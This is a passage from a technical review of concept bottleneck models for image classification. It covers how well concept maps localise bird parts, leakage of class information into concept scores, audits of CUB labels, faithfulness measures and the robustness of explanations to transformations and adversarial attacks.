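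The position prior helps mainly when combined with keypoints. Localisation was 2.9% with neither, about 59% with keypoints for all images but no prior, and 70.4% with both. Ramachandram also tried replacing the keypoints with automatically found clusters of similar patches, but localisation then reached at most 21.4%, partly because some clusters followed branches or fences.

The fixed table guarantees that a wing attribute never reads the beak token, and Ramachandram calls this grounding a structural property of the model. The guarantee held even when localisation was 8.0%, because every wing attribute still read the wing token, whose content came from elsewhere. Even a wing token that attends only to the wing is built from DINOv3 patch tokens, which can contain information about the whole bird.

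Ramachandram infers from a comparison of training methods that joint training leaks information about the species into the exact values of the scores, beyond whether an attribute is present. In the model above, the concept and class parts trained together after an initial stage on concepts alone. Freezing the concept part before training the classifier lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 77.1% but made the attribute probabilities far more reliable, reducing the average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.02. Randomly corrupting half the concepts nearly destroyed the accuracy of the model with the frozen concept part but barely affected the jointly trained one. Localisation was slightly better with joint training, at 70.8% against 64.2%, so well-placed attention did not prevent leakage.

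Separating a part's location from its properties makes errors easier to diagnose. For a Tennessee warbler, the model was at least 97% confident in three wrong attributes of the back, nape and beak. It attended to the right parts but misjudged their properties. For a lazuli bunting, the six most confident predictions were all "blue", and all disagreed with the annotations even though the bird's plumage is blue. The labels or their colour categories may be at fault in this case.

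Ramachandram limits the method to images of a single object in a fairly standard pose. The method also needs a list of parts with typical positions, which suits beaks and tails better than cysts, because a cyst can form in many places in a kidney.

### Foundation models in place of human masks

Two other models take their spatial information from large pre-trained networks instead of annotators. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (LCBM; Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to propose concepts such as "black beak". It then cuts each image into squares and uses CLIP to compare every square with every concept. CLIP processes each square separately, so the comparison can't draw on the rest of the picture. But squares that are too small are hard for CLIP to recognise. On the bird images, 56-pixel squares gave better localisation than 32-pixel squares.

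LCBM learns one prototype vector per concept. A side task predicts the class using, at each image position, only the prototypes of the concepts that CLIP ranks highest there. This trains each prototype to represent image features that match its concept's name. A further loss brings the map of positions that influence a concept's score closer to the map of positions that resemble the concept's prototype.

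On CUB, the area most influential for a concept contained the marked body part 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an earlier model without human concept labels and 53.8% for VLG-CBM, which trains on bounding boxes from an object detector. The influential area also covered 51.2% of the part's box, up from 37.6% in the earlier model. But intersection over union, which penalises marking too much, rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%, so much of the gain in coverage probably came from larger areas. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not designed to identify fine details.

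SALF-CBM, which Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) introduced in *Show and Tell*, can turn any vision network into a concept bottleneck with a map for each concept. They report higher accuracy than the original network on several classification tasks, and better segmentation than common heat-map methods without training on segmentation masks. Users can also explore and correct the model's decisions. Jeon and colleagues object that SALF-CBM can't identify the most likely concept in a given region. Their own prototypes are meant to do this. That matters to a birder who wants to know what the model found in a particular patch, but a map per concept is enough for one who doubts a particular concept's score.

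These methods make location supervision easier to obtain, but the locations are now predicted by another network. If CLIP associates "webbed feet" with water, training on its scores may make the model focus on the water.

### Where the map points and what the score depends on

Jeon and colleagues also blacked out the part of the image that each concept described, such as the beak for "black beak". On CUB, LCBM's concept scores kept 79% of their original value on average, compared with 87% and 90% for the two other models. LCBM's scores therefore depended more on the right region, but most of their value remained when that region was hidden.

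Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, address the same problem by changing the image outside a concept's region. A score that depends only on the beak, for example, should stay the same when other parts of the picture change. They test this with changes designed to fool the model, changes that keep the image realistic, and masks. Saralajew and colleagues use an occlusion test in their audit of CUB.

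Yan and colleagues' removal test measures location and dependence separately. They filled the concept's region with a uniform colour, then did the same to regions of similar size elsewhere on the object. The test counts how often removing the concept's region lowered its score more than removing the others did. If the score did not depend on the region at all, this would happen about half the time. On CUB, they trained EA-CBM with different combinations of the region losses:

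| Region losses in training | CTS | Right region mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbations only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved nearly every map to the right place but barely changed how much the scores depended on that place. Perturbations changed this dependence but moved few maps to the right place. The pattern was similar on the other five datasets, though less extreme on some. On PACO-LVIS, a collection of everyday objects and animals, the full model passed the removal test for only 78.2% of image-concept pairs.

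Because the score averages evidence over all patches, a map can mark the right place even when small changes across the background affect the score more. Suppose an eye fills one of the 256 patches, with evidence of 10 there and −0.5 everywhere else. The displayed map shows only positive evidence, so it marks only the eye. Yet reducing the eye's evidence to zero lowers the score by 0.04, while reducing the evidence in every other patch from −0.5 to −0.6 lowers it by 0.10.

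Token mixing can explain the opposite result, where the score depends on the eye but the map peaks elsewhere. Tokens in other places contain information about the eye, so removing the eye can change their evidence.

The removal test measures how often the right region mattered more, but not how much more. With all three losses, the average fall in the score ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across the datasets, so the effect was small in at least one of them. The model had also trained on images with similar damage, so it may partly have learned to lower a wing score whenever something obscures the wing. The test used a different fill, but on CUB the removed squares followed the same rules as in training. Replacing a red wing with a black one would better test whether "red wing" depends on the wing's colour. A version of this test would be possible with FunnyBirds, one of the six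 datasets, because its birds are computer-generated from interchangeable beaks, wings and tails.

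## Whether concept scores rest on the evidence they name

Papers on concept models often use the word "accuracy" for several kinds of success. Class accuracy and concept accuracy compare the model's answers with the labels. Localisation is about where the evidence for a concept lies, and dependence is about whether the concept's score changes when the named region changes but stays the same when only other regions change. A model can have high class accuracy and high concept accuracy even if its concept scores don't depend on the evidence they name.

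### A "curved beak" score without a beak

Suppose a network identifies a bird's species from its plumage, then gives every concept the value listed for that species. This yields high concept accuracy on CUB-200-2011, because all photographs of a species share the same 112 class-level labels. If the network classifies 80% of the birds correctly, and each wrongly chosen species shares 90 of its 112 labels (about 80%) with the right one, its concept accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% ≈ 96%, about as high as that of real concept models.

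This network gives "curved beak" a high score whenever the plumage belongs to a curved-beaked species, even if someone hides the beak or edits the photograph to straighten it. A localisation test reveals the problem if the network relies on wing plumage, because the map then peaks on the wing instead of the beak. But if the network relies on head plumage, the map peaks near the beak and the concept passes the test.

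### What the bird labels can support

Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the accuracy of concept models on CUB comes from. They first compared the class-level labels with the original image-level ones and found that the two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. When they kept only the annotations that workers were most sure of, agreement rose to just 84%.

Class-level labels don't account for hidden parts or differences within a species, which explains some of their disagreement with the image-level labels. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. The image-level labels also contain mistakes, because only one worker labelled each image. One photograph shows only a bird's head, but its labels include concepts for the body and tail.

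Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score far above 82% on class-level labels only by predicting what is typical of the species. The limit is less certain, because a model that judged each image perfectly might agree with the class-level labels more often than error-prone workers do. One of their results suggests this, since models trained on image-level labels matched the class-level labels on 84% of pairs but matched new image-level labels on only 80%. Still, 84% is well below the 95% reached by models trained on class-level labels, and those models drop to 81% when tested on image-level labels.

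Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the concepts predict the species by training classifiers on the true image-level labels, without the photographs. They left out the class-level labels because each species has a unique list, which a classifier could simply look up. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models do so more than 70% of the time. The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no answers omit shades of colour that a network can detect.

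### Class information outside the scores

The extra accuracy could come from information that reaches the classifier without passing through the scores. This is possible in a concept embedding model (CEM), a CBM variant that gives the classifier a vector for each concept. For concept $j$, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, $v_j^+$ for "present" and $v_j^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept score $\hat c_j$:

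$$v_j=\hat c_j\,v_j^{+}+(1-\hat c_j)\,v_j^{-}.$$

Two photographs can therefore have identical scores but different vectors. In the audit, each concept's vector had 16 numbers, so the classifier received 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts, while the user saw 112 scores.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to predict the species from a finished model's scores or vectors. All figures are class accuracies:

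| Model and training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

With image-level labels, the CEM was 15.3 points more accurate than the probe on its scores, and a probe on its vectors closed the gap. Much of the information behind its predictions was therefore missing from the scores that users see. The gap of 7.2 points with class-level labels is weaker evidence, because an ordinary CBM, which predicts only from its scores, also showed a gap of 3.6 points. That gap presumably reflects differences between the probe and the model's own classifier, and similar differences could account for part of the CEM's gap.

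Using the concept scores from the CBM trained on image-level labels predicts the class with 57% accuracy, compared with 37.5% using the true labels for the same concepts. So the scores contain more information about the species than the annotations do, even without a bypass.

### How class information enters the scores

To find the source, Saralajew and colleagues varied the design of one model and measured how accurately a probe could predict the class from its scores. The most important factor was how much of the image each score could depend on. They replaced ResNet50, whose features can depend on most or all of the image, with BagNets, which compute every feature from a small square of pixels. The largest square, 33 by 33 pixels, covers about 2% of the image.

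| Network | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The researchers conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's concept scores comes from beyond a local patch. The table doesn't fully isolate this effect, because BagNets also recognise the concepts less well. With class-level labels, every wrong concept makes the species harder to recover, whatever evidence the model used. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the visible area.

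Training the scores to predict the species also added class information to them. When BagNet-33 learned concepts and species together, the accuracy of recovering the class from the scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. The length of the network's feature vector also carried class information. A standard CBM scores a concept by multiplying this vector with a vector for the concept, so a longer feature vector can raise many scores at once. In a separate experiment, fixing the lengths of both vectors cut class accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

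### The head as a substitute for the wing

A BagNet score comes from a known patch, so the researchers could check directly whether that patch lay near the right body part. They counted the patch as a hit if its centre was within about 34 pixels of the part's keypoint, in images 224 pixels wide. The model was not trained on the keypoints.

| Body region | Hits, class-level training | Hits, image-level training |
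|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often scored wing and tail concepts from the head. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, and under these labels the species determines every concept. Restricting each score to a small patch therefore doesn't ensure that the model uses the right patch. Image-level labels made this error less common, since two birds of the same species could have different wing labels, but they hardly helped with legs and tails. The high hit rate for head concepts under class-level training isn't evidence that the scores are based on the named features, because a "curved beak" score based on the species' facial markings would also count as a hit.

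Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part that each concept names. In the CEM, the score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated part and 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Blurring the named part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

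Part of this insensitivity may come from the scale. A score close to 1 can change very little even when the underlying number changes a lot. If that number falls from 8 to 4, the score falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. But this does not explain why the named part mattered hardly more than an unrelated one.

BagNet-33 responded more, with an average fall of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its response was far larger when the head was blurred (0.755) than when other parts were (0.135), which fits the localisation results.

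### Changing the image outside the named region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al.) describes three tests of whether a concept's score depends on the right region of the image. The first searches for the change outside the concept's region that moves the concept's score most. The second compares real images that share a concept but differ in others, and records the largest difference in the shared concept's score. The third blacks out either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept.

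The first test used simple images of triangles and squares in fixed positions, with one concept for each shape at each position. The shapes varied independently, so the model could not use one shape to predict another. A seven-layer network identified every shape correctly. Blacking out the shape a concept named changed that concept's score by 0.50, while blacking out another shape changed it by 0.05. But harmful changes found by searching elsewhere in the image could move a score by 1.0, the entire scale. The network mostly used the correct region in normal images, but changes to other pixels could override it.

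The effect grew with the number of layers, even when the researchers fixed either the number of parameters or the area each feature could draw on. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images did not remove it without reducing accuracy.

On natural images, blacking out gave these average changes in concept scores:

| Dataset and model | Named region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
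|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB), CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO), CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO), CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

For the birds, it made almost no difference which part the researchers hid. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was hidden, probably from the body or head. The CBM distinguished the regions better on COCO, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

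The paper suggests that CEMs may help with locality, because the search for harmful changes moved their scores by 0.72 instead of 1.0 on the artificial shapes. The masking results on the same images suggest otherwise. Hiding the right shape changed a CEM's score by 0.380, only slightly more than the 0.355 from hiding another shape, whereas the ordinary model distinguished between the two.

Raman and colleagues also explain why correlated concepts invite this behaviour. Suppose a model already knows several concepts perfectly, and $s$ of them can act as clues to another concept. Each clue occurs with probability at least $\beta$ and is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. Then some predictor that never uses the concept's own region has an error of at most

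$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

With five clues, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.5$, the bound is about 8%. The second term assumes the clues are independent, and five clues that always occur together would provide no more evidence than one. The practical remedy is varied training data, because models trained on more combinations of concepts gave more stable scores when the other concepts in the image changed.

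### What carries over to vision transformers

All the networks in the audit are convolutional, as are those whose depth Raman and colleagues varied. The findings about the labels still apply to any network, because the 82% agreement and the 37.5% reference accuracy involve no image model.

The Concept Transformer predicts the class only from its relevance scores, and it reaches 88.0% accuracy on the birds. This is more than twice the reference accuracy from the true image-level labels of a similar number of concepts, so the scores must carry information beyond those labels. Some of that information may be legitimate visual detail, and some may be cues to the species.

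These studies do not test whether a transformer uses the head in place of the wing when it scores a wing concept. It could easily do so, because every patch token can draw on the whole image, as ResNet50's features can. The removal tests by Yan and colleagues give more direct evidence. When their transformer was not trained on regions, its scores depended more on the named region than on other regions in only about two thirds of cases.

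### Leakage and its measures

A concept score should contain some information about the class, since a red wing really is evidence for certain species. Leakage is the excess over what the concept itself provides. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it through mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Concepts-task leakage occurs when

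$$I(\hat c_j;y)>I(c_j;y),$$

so that the score reveals more about the class than the true label does. Interconcept leakage occurs when the score for one concept reveals more about another concept $k$ than the true label does, or $I(\hat c_j;c_k)>I(c_j;c_k)$.

Take four equally common species and the concept "red wing":

| Species | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 0.9 |
| B | Present | 0.8 |
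| C | Absent | 0.2 |
| D | Absent | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every score is correct, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true label narrows four species to two, which is 1 bit of information, but the score identifies the exact species, which is 2 bits. The extra bit is leakage, and someone who reads 0.8 as "probably a red wing" would not notice it.

Parisini and colleagues produced the same pattern in a trained model. The class was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When they gave the concept loss little weight, the score for the first concept followed the class more closely than the concept itself. They trace leakage to weak supervision of the concepts, incomplete concept lists, overly rich concept representations, and a final classifier that doesn't suit the task. Their two leakage measures also predicted how well models respond to corrections.

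To show how leakage could do harm, they describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts, such as tumour grade, describe the local tissue, but treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for grade also encodes the model's estimate of the spread, a clinician who corrects the grade changes that estimate too.

Mutual information is hard to estimate when scores are continuous or concepts have long vectors. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) therefore checks its leakage measure on artificial data in which the class depends on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term. The experimenters control the size of that term, so they can see whether the measure rises with it.

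Leakage is also a different fault from using the wrong evidence. A network that identified every species correctly from plumage would output exactly the class-level labels. Its leakage would be zero by the definition above, even though its "curved beak" score came from plumage. Rounding scores to 0 or 1, a common remedy for leakage, would change nothing.

### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

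*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are trained. The concept loss requires a score $z_j$ to predict the concept $c_j$, but nothing in the objective prevents $z_j$ from encoding other information, and the class loss rewards the model for including any that helps predict the class. In the example with four species, the scores 0.9 and 0.8 satisfy the concept loss almost equally well, and the difference between them helps tell A from B.

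Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty on $I(z_j;x\mid c_j)$, the information that the score $z_j$ carries about the image $x$ beyond the concept $c_j$. In practice, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which hides small differences. Species A and B then receive nearly the same score, which removes the extra bit.

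To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose properties that the concept list omits. They trained one classifier to predict such a property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the concepts and the model's internal scores together. The uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) is the share of the property's total uncertainty that the scores remove. The table compares the models, using the strictest version of the Minimal CBM:

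| Dataset | URR, CBM | URR, CEM | URR, Minimal CBM | Class accuracy, CBM | Class accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 27.2% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The most striking case is Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated rooms with one object in each. The class was the object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size, which reveal very little about shape. The CBM predicted every concept and shape correctly, but the model that kept only the concepts classified only 30% of the shapes correctly, so almost all the CBM's class accuracy must have come from leakage. The CBM's scores even contained information that was useless for the task, including some about the orientation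 of the scene.

The effects are much smaller on natural images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, even the strictest penalty removed little of the leakage. On CUB, an ordinary network without concepts had a URR of 3.8%, the same as the CBM, and all the differences were close to the spread between runs. This is probably because the concepts in the test nearly identify the species. Under class-level labels, the species determines all the omitted attributes, so the scores have little uncertainty left to remove. A low URR on CUB is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't leak.

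Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the lower class accuracy a defect, because it means that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that few real concept lists contain everything a task requires. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles, however well it learns the others. The classifier then has to get the information that the image adds to the concepts, $I(y;x\mid c)$, some other way, or the model stays inaccurate. He argues that few people would use an inaccurate model.

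He therefore distinguishes benign leakage, which meets two conditions. The model's representation of concept $j$ must split into a part $\bar c_j$, which a correction changes, and a remainder $r_j$, which it leaves alone. The conditions are

$$I(y;r\mid c)\approx I(y;x\mid c),\qquad I(y;\bar c_j\mid r_j,\hat c_{-j})\approx I(y;c_j\mid c_{-j}),$$

where $r$ contains all the remainders, and $\hat c_{-j}$ and $c_{-j}$ refer to the other concepts. The first condition requires the remainders to hold what the concept list lacks. The second requires $\bar c_j$ to contribute what the concept itself would contribute. In the example with four species, a benign model would give A and B the same score for "red wing" and use a separate, unnamed number to tell them apart.

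To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss for class errors that remain after the true labels replace all the predicted concepts, and tested it on the birds using only 22 concepts. A "hybrid" CBM with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% class accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM restricted to the concepts. The hybrid predicted the concepts about equally well and could still benefit from corrections.

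He then compared which inputs mattered most in the two final classifiers. On average, the hybrid and restricted models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two restricted models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. He argues that if the restricted model counts as interpretable, it is hard to say why the hybrid should not.

Comparing individual weights leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed units. Each may have a small weight, but together they account for the difference of almost 26 points. For at least a quarter of the test images, the hybrid model was right and the restricted one was wrong, and a list of concept scores would not show why.

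Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. This argument conflates two kinds of explanation. The concepts in such a model can't explain why the bird belongs to its species, but they do explain why the model gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

The dispute is largely about what users need. Someone who wants an accurate tool and a partial explanation of its decisions has good grounds to accept benign leakage, but someone auditing an individual decision needs to know how much of it came from outside the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but only after an audit has established where the extra information comes from. The two conditions don't establish this because they concern how the model stores information. A "curved beak" score based on the plumage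 could satisfy both.

### Benchmarks with a known rule

With real photographs, no one knows all the relevant concepts or how many labels are wrong. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used CUB. They built artificial datasets in which they controlled the concepts, the labels and the rule that connects them.

In one experiment, models classified cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from features such as the shape of their feet. The true rule depended on whether the feet were pointed or flat, and each kind came in five varieties. To imitate annotators who see only some robots, the researchers replaced the pointed-or-flat concept with six concepts, one for each variety in the training images. In the test images, 40% of the robots had feet of another variety. All six concepts were false for these robots,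 so the concepts gave no information about whether the feet were pointed.

Correcting a CBM's concept values can't make up for a concept missing from its list. With every concept set to its true value, the CBM was right for only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. With the original concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

Before any corrections, the CEM, which can pass along other information from the image, scored 85.8%, against 77.6% for the CBM. This supports the case for leakage when concepts are missing. A probe trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time, so the vectors did contain the missing concept. But a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the concept was not in a form that a classifier trained on the familiar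 robots could use consistently.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested concepts that CLIP or a language model had chosen or labelled. They rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no, so that 0.8 became "yes". This didn't change which concepts the model judged present, yet accuracy fell by about as much as when they substituted the true labels. The models had been relying on the exact values of the scores. Since many recent models avoid human annotation in this way, rounding is a simple check for leakage, although it can't detect information in scores that are already close to 0 or 1.

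Average concept accuracy can mislead, as a second dataset shows. Models check Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. If a model misjudges each concept 1% of the time, independently of the others, it makes at least one error on about 24% of boards. At 3%, the share is 56%. When the researchers made the images blurrier, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with at least one misjudged concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

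### Concepts extracted from finished models

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined methods that extract concept vectors from a trained network without annotations and assign each concept an importance for each class. If the explanation is faithful, the concepts and importances together should reproduce the network's output.

Earlier tests often deleted the important concepts and measured how far the network's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests because nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and the altered input may be unlike anything the network has processed. Their objection also applies to blurring and blacking out parts of birds, although comparing the result with control regions reduces the problem.

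Their own measure, called SURF, adds up the concepts in the simplest way. For class $i$, it predicts the output

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,P_{ik}(h),$$

where $h$ is the network's last internal vector, $P_{ik}(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ for that class and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance. SURF then compares the predictions with the real outputs for all classes. One of its two error measures is half the sum of the differences in class probability, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

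To check the measure itself, they started with an explanation that had to be perfect, the weights of the network's own last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts too. They compared SURF with the measures that came with two existing methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP:

| Explanation | SURF error | Same top class, SURF | Same top class, ICE | Same top class, ConceptSHAP |
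|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 97.5% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Everything random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 97.6% |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so random ones still received a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network to convert the concepts back into the original vectors, and a completely random explanation scored far higher on it than the perfect one. Matching the top class isn't enough either. In the second row, the explanation with random importances almost always gave the right class, but its probabilities were badly wrong.

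Kumar and Ahuja tested seven extraction methods on a convolutional network that recognises objects, and judged none of them faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. Another method matched the network's top class 99.7% of the time but had an error of 0.384. In concept bottleneck models with a linear classifier, the step from concept scores to class is exact, because the model computes the class from those scores.

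The only vision transformer tested estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. The sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the transformer's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the explanation from another method, CDISCO, differed by 32.6 years. The other five methods produced no result for this model. Two of them require internal values that are never negative, which a vision transformer does not provide. SURF covers only the last layer, so even a low error would not show which part of the face a concept came from.

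## Whether explanations survive changes to the image

People rotate and crop photographs, scanners add noise, and models are often used on a different collection of images from the one they were trained on. The fifth premise of the case for alignment is that concept scores stay accurate and keep depending on the right evidence through all these changes. Researchers call a model "robust" if it still works under any one of these three kinds of change, but robustness to each is a different property.

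If someone moves the picture, for example by flipping it, the map for "curved beak" should move with it and the score should stay the same. Both the map and the score should stay the same when the change is too small to matter to a person, such as faint noise or an adversarial change (a slight alteration computed to mislead the model). Under distribution shift, researchers usually measure only whether the classifier still names the right class.

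A good result on one of these tests is little evidence that an explanation will do well on the others, or that it was right to begin with. For example, a model that gave every image the same scores and the same uniform map would pass the first two tests perfectly.

### Maps that should move with the image

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned the first property into a measurement. Take a set $G$ of reversible transformations, such as flips and quarter turns, and let $e(x)$ be the explanation for image $x$. An explanation is invariant if it stays the same when the image is transformed, and equivariant if it transforms along with the image. The equivariance score is

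$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(e(gx),\;g\,e(x)\big),$$

and the invariance score replaces $g\,e(x)$ with $e(x)$. Both reach 1 when the explanation behaves perfectly. Suppose all the attention for "black eye" falls on one patch. After a flip, it should all fall on the mirrored patch. If half of it goes to some other patch instead, the cosine for that flip is 0.71.

Crabbé and van der Schaar expect heat maps to be equivariant and lists of concepts to be invariant. Attention-based concept models produce both, so evaluating them requires an equivariance score for the heat maps and an invariance score for the concepts.

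Their experiments also show that an unchanged prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. They trained a convolutional network whose design strongly favours giving the same answer for rotated and reflected photographs. Its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the gradients, from which many heat maps are made, lost their equivariance. A vision transformer has less invariance built in, because shifting a photograph by eight pixels changes the contents of every patch, and shifting it by a whole patch gives every piece of the bird a new position embedding.

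Sinha and colleagues make the most direct claim to this kind of robustness for ASCENT-ViT, the model with a feature pyramid. They support it with a few test photographs of birds and report no score. The maps still mark the front and back of the wing in photographs the researchers rotated and cropped, and the eyes and beak in photographs they flipped and rotated. They also call the Concept Transformer fragile to minor transformations because it ignores scale, but they don't show its maps for the same photographs, so nobody can tell whether the pyramid made a difference.

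A proper test would run both models on all the test photographs, with flips, rotations, crops and zooms of several strengths. It would compare each new map with the original map, transformed in the same way as the photograph. It would also compare each new map with the annotated body parts in their new positions, because a map that was wrong from the start can still move correctly. Cropping can remove a part entirely, so the comparison would have to leave out concepts no longer in view.

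The scores need a separate check because zooming is likely to distort them. ASCENT-ViT averages over patches, as the Concept Transformer does, so a concept's influence depends on how much of the image it covers. Suppose attention matches an annotated mask perfectly and a wing covers 30 of the 196 patches. Those patches contribute about 0.15 to the wing's relevance. After a twofold zoom, the wing covers 120 patches, which contribute about 0.61, although the bird is the same. Features at several scales may help the model recognise the wing at both sizes, but they don't correct for the change in area.

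### Attacks that change the concepts and leave the class alone

Two of the three researchers behind ASCENT-ViT had earlier worked on the second kind of robustness. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attacked ordinary concept bottleneck models. Most adversarial attacks try to change the predicted class. These look for a small change $\delta$ that alters the concepts while the class stays the same:

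$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x).$$

Here $f$ gives the concept scores, $D$ measures how far the predicted concepts have changed in the direction the attacker wants, and no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. An erasure attack removes detected concepts from the model's predictions, an introduction attack adds undetected ones, and a confounding attack does both.

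In one knee x-ray example, an attacker raises the score for bone spurs while the predicted severity of the disease stays the same. A doctor who trusted the score might prescribe medicine or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

The defence is a form of adversarial training. For each training image, the method searches for the small change that most increases the concept error, then trains the model to predict the correct concepts for both the original and the altered image. In the "hybrid" version, the model learns only concepts for the first half of training, then learns concepts and classes together.

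| Training | Erased, birds | Erased, knee x-rays | Introduced, birds | Overlap after confounding, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 62% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 54% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Joint, with defence | 32% | 5% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 23% | 1% | 23% | 0.54 |

The third column of figures gives the number of introduced concepts as a percentage of the number originally present. The last column gives the number of concepts that appear on both the list from before the attack and the list from after it, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them.

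An attack that did not target the concept scores erased only 1% of the bird concepts, so a test that targeted only the class would have missed the weakness.

Sinha, Huai and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because it ties them to the class through accidental correlations. The results on bird images fit this explanation, but those on knee x-rays fit it only in part. Under the confounding attack, concept values for the x-rays moved more with sequential training (1.06 on average) than with joint training (0.57).

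The defence made these attacks less effective but did not stop them on the bird images. Its training and testing used much the same kind of search for misleading changes, so a different search might find stronger attacks. Random noise of the same size would do far less harm than a change chosen to mislead. For a clinic with no attackers, the main lesson is that when a diagnosis stays the same, the reasons for it may still have changed.

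### Later work on attacks

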